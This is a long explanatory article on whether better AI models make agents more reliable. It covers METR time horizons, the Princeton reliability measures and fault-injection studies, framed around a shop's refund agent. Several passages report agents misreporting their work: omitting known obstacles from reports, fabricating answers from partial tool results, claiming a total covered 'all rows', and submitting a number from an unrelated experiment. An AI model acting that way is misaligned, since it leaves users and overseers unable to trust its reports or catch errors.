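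When Qwen3 models were trained to write out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The paper suggests two causes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, may make it aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. The models also couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh.

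In the last experiment, models received many words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models could not get past six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99 percent accuracy per step and Claude Sonnet 4's to about 99.95 percent, so a difference of four hundredths of a percentage point made the list five times as long. All these models are now more than a year old.

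This is good evidence that execution improves with better models, and that training can remove a weakness that extra size did not. It is much weaker evidence about agents in a shop, because the dictionary was always complete and correct. The researchers also call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on longer and more realistic tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which this curve predicts success half the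 time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

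A shop could not use an agent that fails half the time, so the 80 percent horizon matters more to it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results, gives 25 minutes for GPT-5. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. That model's 50 percent horizon was about 16 hours, as the cognitive scientist Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The last column of the table shows what the 80 percent horizon would be if an agent had the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, as in the formula for steps.

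| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | about 5 h |

The 27 hours of November come from a different set of tasks, so they do not belong beside the four hours of early 2026.

The gap between the two horizons is an imperfect measure of how erratic a model is, because it combines tasks the model cannot do with tasks it does only sometimes. Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on about a third of them in every run, failed on another third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest. A team could keep tasks the model cannot do away from the agent once it had identified them, but it can't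 tell from the horizons which tasks those are.

Six runs are also too few to establish high reliability, because an agent with a 90 percent success rate will pass all six more than half the time. METR gives no 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR expects the horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. If that is right, low reliability is mostly a temporary problem. A fourfold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons equals two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, in about seven months models would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks where they now succeed 50 percent of the time. On a curve of METR's type, a fourfold gap also implies that the 99 percent horizon is 1/99 of the 50 percent one.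 For Claude Mythos Preview that would be about ten minutes, long enough for a person to handle a simple refund, and the delay from 50 to 99 percent would be about two years. This is perhaps the best argument from METR's data for waiting for better models, but it extrapolates far beyond the success rates METR has measured.

Marcus objects that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent reliability, so nobody knows whether the trend holds there. The fits have other weaknesses. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small gain in skill can therefore greatly lengthen an 80 percent horizon in that range, such as GPT-5's.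 Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes far more improvement than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses. METR's results could include such gains, because METR picks a suitable harness for each model and adjusts it before the test. Rising horizons therefore show that models and their software together can do longer tasks, but not that the software is becoming unnecessary.

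### The same models on messier work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the whole approach, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and very few are "punishing". This design mostly excludes problems such as missing data and contradictory records.

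OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. These large gains in seven months support the view that better models will bring reliability. But success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

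Naam finds much shorter horizons in such data at 80 percent success, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The comparison with METR's four hours is rough, since METR times people who are new to a task and an expert may need a tenth as long. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. That adjustment makes sense for judging the model's skill, but the lower, unadjusted figure is a better guide to how an agent copes with unclear requests and broken tools, because it counts the failures they cause.

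In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

### Repairing mistakes

The formula p^n is too pessimistic because, under it, a single mistake makes the whole task fail. People often make mistakes in long projects and still finish them, because they go back and fix what they got wrong. An agent that does the same succeeds more often than p^n.

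Suppose an agent makes an error at one step in 100 but repairs nine of every ten errors before they do harm. Only one step in 1,000 then stays wrong, so the agent can finish tasks as long as a model that is 99.9 percent accurate per step but can't repair its errors could. Learning to repair nine errors in ten may be easier than cutting the error rate tenfold.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the same agent, while reviewing its work, changes one right step in every 100 into a wrong one, 98.9 percent of its steps end up right, slightly fewer than the 99 percent it would have had without review. A useful reviewer must leave correct work alone, which is hard for a model that cannot tell which steps are wrong.

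*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that telling models to verify their answers at each turn did not fully stop self-conditioning. It presents training as a more promising approach and traces the idea to 2015 work by Ranzato and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a model to correct mistakes in its own output.

The reasoning models' success in the dictionary test shows that they stopped making new errors, but it doesn't show that they corrected old ones. The test scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong. A model could pass turn 100 by adding 12 to a false total of 340 and answering 352. Similarly, in the shop, an agent that reads the wrong order total and then performs every later step perfectly still refunds $80.

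The runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated show that agents in more realistic settings do repair some errors, but they have to repair them early because one wrong step tends to lead to another.

### Repair requires noticing

An agent can repair only the errors it notices. If one error in five leaves no sign the agent can detect, repairing all the others makes the tasks it can complete half the time at most five times as long. For an agent that errs once in 100 steps, that is an increase from 69 steps to about 346. Errors from outside the model set a similar limit. If the nightly job corrupts one order total in 200, a model that trusts the order record will get those refunds wrong even if it never misreads anything.

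Timeouts, idempotency keys and saved progress also deal with events outside the model. A better model does not stop a connection from dropping after the payment service has moved the money. The safeguards most likely to become unnecessary are those that guard against the model's own mistakes, such as a limit of ten steps or a second agent that rereads each message.

People who expect better models to bring reliability can answer that noticing a problem is also a skill. A stronger model might find $80 odd for this lamp, open the payment record unprompted, and see the $72. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* says its findings describe current models and may change with further training, and self-conditioning did disappear in models trained to reason. Training could also produce a habit of cross-checking.

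Whether better models will be more reliable depends on what their training rewards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Spotting a plausible but wrong total seems to require similar judgment, but developers can make it checkable by planting wrong totals in training tasks and rewarding models that catch them. The skill would then come from deliberate training for reliability, which would somewhat weaken the view that it arrives by itself.

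Recent releases suggest that some parts of reliability do not come automatically with better models. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which states that these two models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In such cases the model had detected the problem but left it out of its report, so users could not step in. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) similarly describes work that looked finished but contained mistakes that people had to correct.

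### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

A more general argument is that reliability doesn't need separate study because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues describe this objection to their own work, though they disagree with it. A model that is right 100 percent of the time is also perfectly consistent, and if it claims to be certain, its confidence is always justified. They compare it to a classifier that makes no errors and so cannot make more errors for one group of people than for another.

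They reply that the argument holds only at the limit, and that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect this to last, because researchers keep building harder tests as models improve. Below the limit, two models with the same accuracy can still differ as Agents A and B did. They measured only small gains in reliability over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly.

Language models still seem far from reliable at demanding office work. On a test using real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

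For consistency, though, the objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100 percent. At an average success rate of 75 percent, pass^20 can be anywhere from 0.3 to 75 percent, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. At 99 percent it must be between 82 and 99 percent, and at 99.9 percent between 98 and 99.9. As accuracy rises, two models with the same average can differ less in consistency.

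Rabanser and colleagues point out that a model can do very well on its benchmark and still get much worse when its input changes slightly. Similarly, high accuracy with working tools does not guarantee any minimum accuracy with broken ones. An agent could get every refund right for a year while the order records were correct, then refund too much on every discounted lamp once the nightly job stopped copying the discounts.

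## The view that reliability is a separate property

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University want developers to measure reliability separately from average success, as engineers do in industries where failures can kill people. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and requires tests of sensors under extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. Nuclear regulators set response times for reactor computers and model thousands of ways a plant could fail. Rabanser and colleagues find four concerns that recur across such fields. Consistency means that a system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. Robustness means that it keeps working when conditions get worse. Predictability means that it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that its failures do limited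 harm.

Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the need for such measures with a dispute over a refund. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if he had already travelled. The airline refused his claim because its policy ruled this out. The customer sued, and a tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had shown no uncertainty and had not referred him to anyone who knew the policy. They argue that testing the chatbot's confidence against its accuracy would have exposed the weakness, which is plausible, although nobody ran the test.

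The classical definition of reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, engineers must know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and where it will run. Rabanser and colleagues think none of this is settled for agents. For example, it may be unclear whether an agent has failed if it pays the right refund after skipping an identity check, and engineers can't predict everything customers will write. They therefore measure several kinds of behaviour as a first step, and note that software engineers also counted defects for years before they had formal models of reliability.

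### Twelve measures

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay the same |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tool calls fail, relative to normal accuracy |
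| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
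| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is calculated from the variance of a single attempt's outcome. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The score for the task is 1 minus the ratio of the variance to this maximum, or 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)^2. The agent's score is the average of its task scores.

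The two agents from the first section, which both average 75 percent, get very different scores. Agent A's result on each task never changes, so every task contributes 1 and the agent's consistency is 1.0. Agent B, with p = 0.75 on every task, scores (2 × 0.75 − 1)^2, or 0.25. Unlike pass^k, this measure scores steady failure as highly as steady success, so an agent that never solved anything would also score 1.0.

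With only a few runs per task, the formula makes erratic agents look steadier than they are, because some tasks come out the same way every time by luck. Over five runs per task, Agent B would score about 0.40 on average instead of 0.25. The score also depends partly on accuracy. At an average accuracy of 75 percent, the true score cannot be lower than 0.25, and at 95 percent it cannot be lower than 0.81.

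An agent can also reach the same result by different routes in different runs. Suppose the refund agent reads the order, payment and shipping records and then pays, but in another run it reads the shipping record first. Both runs use each action equally often, so the mix of actions is perfectly consistent. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, one deletion and one insertion, in a list of four actions, so the consistency score for the sequence is only 0.5.

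The study measures fault robustness by dividing accuracy with injected faults by accuracy without them, capping the ratio at 1. If the agent handles 80 percent of cases correctly when the tools work and 60 percent when some calls fail, it scores 0.75. Because only correct results count, the measure cannot distinguish honest failure from fabrication. An agent that admits it could not reach the payment service fails the task, as does one that invents a refund.

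An agent's stated confidence can help the shop in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent is 80 percent confident about each of a set of refunds, about 80 percent of them should be right. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The study measures it by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random guessing gives about 0.5. The Brier score improves with both calibration and discrimination. The study's version is 1 minus the average of (c − y)^2, where c is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

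The following agents all get 75 percent of refunds right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 75 percent | 1.00 | No better than chance | 0.81 |
| 95 percent when right, 30 percent when wrong | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Always 100 percent | 0.75 | No better than chance | 0.75 |

An agent that is right 75 percent of the time and always states 75 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the staff cannot use its confidence to decide which refunds to check. If the agent instead states 95 percent when it is right and 30 percent when it is wrong, its calibration is worse, but the staff can catch every mistake by checking everything below 50 percent. For an agent that always claims certainty, the Brier score equals its accuracy, so the score can rise without the agent getting any better at recognising its failures.

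The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Minor violations in 10 percent of cases give the same score, 0.975, as serious violations in 2.5 percent. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the agent's transcript and judges whether the agent broke a rule, such as the rule against refunding more than the customer paid, which an $80 refund for the $72 lamp would break. But if the agent never opened the payment record, the $72 may not appear in the transcript, and the judge then could not detect the violation.

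Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score, using only the Brier score for predictability. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 survey, gives the same reason for looking at severity separately: most agent failures are harmless, but a few are catastrophic.

### Two years of models

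The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, and it uses two benchmarks. The first is GAIA's validation set, whose 165 questions are usually easy for people but require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. The second is *τ-bench*, from which the study uses 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

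Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. For further runs, GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. The researchers also changed field names and date formats, and gave each tool call a 20 percent chance of a simulated fault. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

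Overall reliability rose slightly, with a moderate gain on *τ-bench* and hardly any on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both. Models from all three companies followed much the same pattern, which suggests that no company had found a solution the others lacked.

Consistency was one of the weakest areas. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, which describes an earlier version of the paper with 14 models, put outcome consistency at 30 to 75 percent. According to the final paper, readers found a mistake in how an earlier version stated that calculation, so the range is only a rough guide. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

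Rewording the instructions hurt performance more than tool faults did. Most models scored close to the maximum under injected faults and changed formats, but the fault injector retried most failed calls before the agent saw a problem, and most of the remaining faults were easy to notice. Reworded instructions lowered accuracy by amounts that varied widely between models, and several dropped sharply on GAIA. The paper suggests that misunderstandings are less likely on *τ-bench* because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different search.

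Newer models' confidence was better calibrated than that of older ones, especially among Claude models, though most remained badly overconfident on *τ-bench*. Discrimination improved on *τ-bench* from almost nothing, but it did not noticeably improve on GAIA and got worse there in some recent models. On *τ-bench*, setting aside the lowest-confidence answers helped most models no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

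The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, so the refund agent would have to improve most at handling charges and refunds.

### How much of this comes with capability

Several of these results support the expectation that better models will bring reliability. Calibration improved, violations fell, and agents coped well with the tool faults that reached them. Models trained to reason were generally more reliable, though their reliability rose more slowly than their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety. If so, general capability alone did not produce those gains. Outsiders cannot check this because the companies do not disclose enough about their training.

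The overall score may also make progress look slower than it was. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. Reliability can also improve quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if the trend in their earlier results continued linearly, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They also think high-stakes autonomous work needs an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent before reliability stops being a separate concern. The study doesn't test either expectation, since no agent in it came close to those levels.

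*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, tested more accurate agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent must run the code behind a published scientific paper and reproduce a result. The team repeated the tasks five times with five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, both in its results and in the amount of text it processed. This supports the rival view, but five agents are a small sample. Part of the link is also arithmetic, because a very accurate agent cannot be very inconsistent in its results.

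The same agents were much worse at judging their own work. They succeeded in 93 percent of runs but stated an average confidence of 32.1 percent. If they had claimed certainty every time, they would have been off by seven points instead of about 61. No agent's confidence separated its successes from its failures better than chance. Their confidence fell as more commands returned errors, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. The agents had apparently recovered from the errors and then counted them as reasons for doubt. A team that had its staff check every low-confidence result would mostly be checking correct work. Calibration therefore does not necessarily improve as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

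Agents given the same work also differ in how consistent their results are. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks for each model and found that results varied on 18 percent of them for GPT-Sol and 46 percent for Sonnet. Part of that difference may come from how the tasks were selected, since the mix of earlier passes and failures differed between models. Some repeat runs did better than the original and others did worse, so the average over all tasks barely changed.

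Training can also change consistency. Milletarì and Kundu compare an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained version had a higher average success rate and appeared to succeed more often on all of several attempts at the same task. But when the models were allowed many attempts, both versions solved about the same share of tasks at least once. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more regularly at tasks it could already solve sometimes. When a higher average comes from better consistency in this way, it is hard to separate capability sharply from reliability.

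### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models can fail erratically even on short tasks that involve no tools. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions about texts and pictures. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers measured whether a model was consistently right across variants and repeated tries.

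The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once in four tries. But when they had to be right consistently, they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

If errors are independent, multiplication explains much of the drop for the best models, since 0.97^4 is about 0.885. The family score can also fall because a model always gets the same variant wrong, which would make it more like Agent A than Agent B. The effect is similar for a user who words a question however it comes to mind, since the model can answer correctly and later fail on a near copy.

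Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols. This weakens the idea that a model can fix its remaining errors by thinking for longer. A model that misreads the amount on a scanned receipt will probably reason correctly from the wrong number.

The exam overstates how often models fail at ordinary easy questions, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress on it over the six months before the launch. Kelly and colleagues left out tools so that their results would reflect the model and not its harness. Their exam therefore gives better evidence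 of inconsistency in models than of what agents do when a payment lookup fails.

### What the scores leave out

Two benchmarks are a small base for a claim about agents in general, and one of them has only 26 airline tasks. A single task there changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points, so minor differences between models may be chance. Rabanser and colleagues also found that nearly every agent looked more predictable on the 26 verified tasks than on all 50. Errors in the answer key can produce this difference, because an agent that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

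The rewordings and format changes also kept all the information intact, so the study measures stability only when the form of the information changes, which is just part of what the shop needs to know. An agent might handle "my lamp came broken, refund pls" as well as it handles a formal letter and still do badly when the order number is missing. It might process renamed fields correctly and still use an order total that conflicts with the payment record.

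Each benchmark used only one harness, and the choice of harness can greatly affect results. Nadgir and colleagues report that on CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9 percent of tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI but 51.3 percent with another harness, CORE-Agent. Even when Claude Opus 4.5 solved the same share of tasks in two harnesses, 82.1 percent, its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. These differences support the people who look to the software around the model for reliability.

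Different models can respond differently to missing data even when the harness stays the same. In one CORE-Agent run, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because a link pointed to a directory that did not exist. It searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a similar broken link on the same task in the same harness, repaired it and got the right answer.

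Any single score also depends on choices that others could make differently. An agent that scores 0.95 on consistency, 0.95 on robustness and 0.50 on predictability has the same average, 0.80, as one that scores 0.80 on all three, but it would be a poor choice for a shop that relies on the agent to say when it is unsure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the Princeton measures but deliberately keeps them separate, and it recommends setting a minimum for acceptable results before testing starts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability and governability to the four dimensions for agents that keep memories or act on outside systems. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are subjective, and say they fixed their list of measures before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it.

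Consistency is not always desirable. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be of little use, and an agent that can reach a result in several ways may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let users drop measures that don't suit their purpose. They also ask for less reliability where a person reviews the output, so an agent that fails unpredictably in 10 percent of cases may be a useful assistant even if it shouldn't work alone.

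For refunds, some variation between runs is harmless, such as whether the agent reads the order record or the payment record first. But if it skips the payment record in some runs, it will miss the conflict between $80 and $72 in those runs. As long as the two records agree, every refund will still be correct and outcome consistency will be perfect. The mix of actions will already differ from run to run, though, and the shop could see that before it pays out a wrong amount.

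## Do agents notice when a tool fails?

The three views imply different behavior from an agent that reads an order total of $80 for a $72 lamp. People who rely on the surrounding software expect the agent to accept the number, while people who rely on better models expect a stronger model to question it. If reliability is separate from general ability, a model's general ability will poorly predict how it handles a bad result. Since 2024, researchers have tested such expectations by breaking tools on purpose.

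### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models a calculator that returned wrong results. They generated 300 arithmetic problems and altered each result by changing a digit, shifting its magnitude or flipping its sign. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The models did much worse with this calculator than with none, because they often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Without written reasoning, GPT-3.5 got 23 percent of the problems right and GPT-4 got 76 percent.

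The same models did better when they only had to accept or reject a result. On an equal mix of right and wrong results, GPT-3.5 judged 79 percent correctly and GPT-4 judged 92 percent. The larger models even rejected most of the wrong results for problems they could not solve themselves. So a model may be able to recognise an error and still pass it on when its job is to give an answer.

Errors that changed more characters were easier to catch, while the size of the numerical error mattered much less. If order totals work the same way, a model would be more likely to miss the error if a $72 total were reported as $12 than if it were reported as $80. The $12 error is much larger but changes only one digit.

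All five models are long out of date. The test was also easier than most real cases in one respect, because a model can check a calculator by doing the sum itself but has to read a record to find out what a customer paid.

### Loud and quiet faults in longer tasks

Kraishan tested whether agents noticed a fault in the middle of a longer task. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated file systems, travel bookings and trading accounts. Six models made 1,920 runs. Four fifths of these had one planned fault each, usually within the first few calls. Kraishan excluded 226 runs in which the planned fault never happened, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool.

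Another language model measured noticing by reading one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, then judging whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told whether there had been a fault. Its judgments matched a person's in 85.9 percent of the 92 runs that both labelled.

Agents noticed 91.3 percent of loud faults and 58.8 percent of quiet ones. The three loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, and each gave the agent an error message to read. Agents noticed the three at rates within one percentage point of one another, even though the faults call for very different responses. A timeout may need only a second try, while a missing tool needs a new plan.

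The 58.8 percent figure overstates how often agents noticed a quiet fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of the fault-free runs in which the call succeeded. If agents raise false alarms at that rate whatever the tool returns, then 26.8 of the 58.8 points are false alarms. The other 32 points, out of a possible 73.2, imply that agents noticed about 44 percent of quiet faults. The same correction gives 88 percent for loud faults. These figures are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, and the 95 percent interval for quiet faults runs from 46 to 71 percent before the correction.

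Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers do not detect quiet faults, so an agent that catches 44 percent of them helps, but that rate is still far too low for a shop to rely on.

Some altered values contradicted something the agent could see, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. Others may have looked normal, so missing them was not necessarily the agent's fault. The study did not measure how many a careful person would have caught. *RITE* (2026), which tests agents for online shops, also includes errors that are hard to spot, such as a nearly identical product in place of the right one.

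### What a fault costs

Recovery is hard to measure because agents vary from run to run even when nothing goes wrong. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the simulated system in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time, so the baseline for recovery rates is 63.3 percent rather than 100 percent.

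Compared with the normal variation between fault-free runs, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9 percent. Runs with a timeout, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value recovered 59 to 60 percent of the time, which is within that variation. If the study had assumed that fault-free runs always agree, all four faults would have looked harmful.

Agents missed many corrupted values, but these did little damage in the test because it checked the state of the system and not what the agent told the user. An agent that read a wrong delivery date and passed it on to the customer could still pass, since nothing in the database would change. The same agent would fail if it read a wrong order total and refunded that amount. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found a similar pattern with faults copied from real production incidents. Wrong values spread in about one in five of the runs where the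 researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed as complete.

Among runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. This link became weaker and statistically uncertain once the analysis also allowed for differences between models. Across all kinds of fault, agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed the fault (55.6 percent of runs) or not (55.7 percent), but this comparison is misleading because agents were least likely to notice corrupted values, which also had little effect on the final state.

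### Partial results lead to false answers

Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents on 30 tasks, giving them eight tools that worked on real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had two routes to the right answer, and nine kinds of fault could block the first. The agents completed 2,100 runs with planned faults, and a separate language model graded each final answer against the known correct one.

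Agents answered correctly in 19 to 68 percent of runs and fabricated in 6 to 26 percent, depending on the model. A model's success rate was a poor guide to how it failed, which is good evidence for treating the two separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly at similar rates, 63 and 68 percent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated in about half of its failed runs and DeepSeek-V4 in about one in six. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, failed far more often than either, but only about a third of its failures were fabrications.

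Outcomes also depended on the kind of fault. Partial results led to fabrication in 38.3 percent of runs, more than twice the rate for any other fault. That figure is probably too low, since the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example because the tool had only one row to return. Refused permissions led to honest failure in 78.1 percent of runs and to fabrication in 15.3 percent. Agents rarely got the right answer after a refusal, partly because the test prevented them from changing the file's permissions.

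Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model, but their analysis supports this only modestly. The type of fault accounts for 6.1 percent of the variation in fabrication between runs and the model for 3.8 percent, so most of the variation comes from other sources. Both figures also depend on which faults and models the researchers chose.

### A total from half the rows

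The agent that reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 shows why partial results are hard to catch. It received only half the rows, but they were genuine and it added them correctly, and the wrong total is as believable as the right one. Its only false claim was that the sum covered "all rows".

Even if the agent had known that half the rows were missing, doubling its total to $64,000 would not have given a sound estimate. Reading the file again would have returned the same half, because the fault was persistent. Counting the lines in the file with a different command could have revealed the missing rows, but nothing in the result gave the agent a reason to do so.

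Agents seldom looked for the reason when a tool returned partial or garbled data. In 554 of the 609 runs where this happened, they repeated the call at most once, and 27.8 percent of those runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it.

The data count against another possible explanation for fabrication, that agents usually invent an answer after many failed retries. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7 percent of runs, against 20.7 percent for agents that retried at most once. But this comparison makes retrying look better than it is. A partial result never counts as a visible failure, so all the runs with partial results fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When the tool refused access, fabrication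 stayed between 11 and 15 percent however often the agent retried. The data therefore do not show that retrying makes agents less likely to fabricate.

### Changing only what the tool returns

Faults can differ in which tool they affect and whether a retry helps, as well as in the response the tool returns. A second try may clear a timeout, for example, but not a refused permission. To isolate the effect of the response, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point for the same length of time and changed only what it returned. They ran 27 tasks three times with each of the four models.

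| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing the partial data with a plain refusal cut fabrication by more than half. The share of correct answers rose by 18.5 points, while the share of honest failures hardly changed. Agents apparently had a reason to try the second route when the tool refused, but not when it returned partial data. For the shop, an order tool that returned an error whenever it could not read a discount would probably lead to more correct refunds than one that returned $80.

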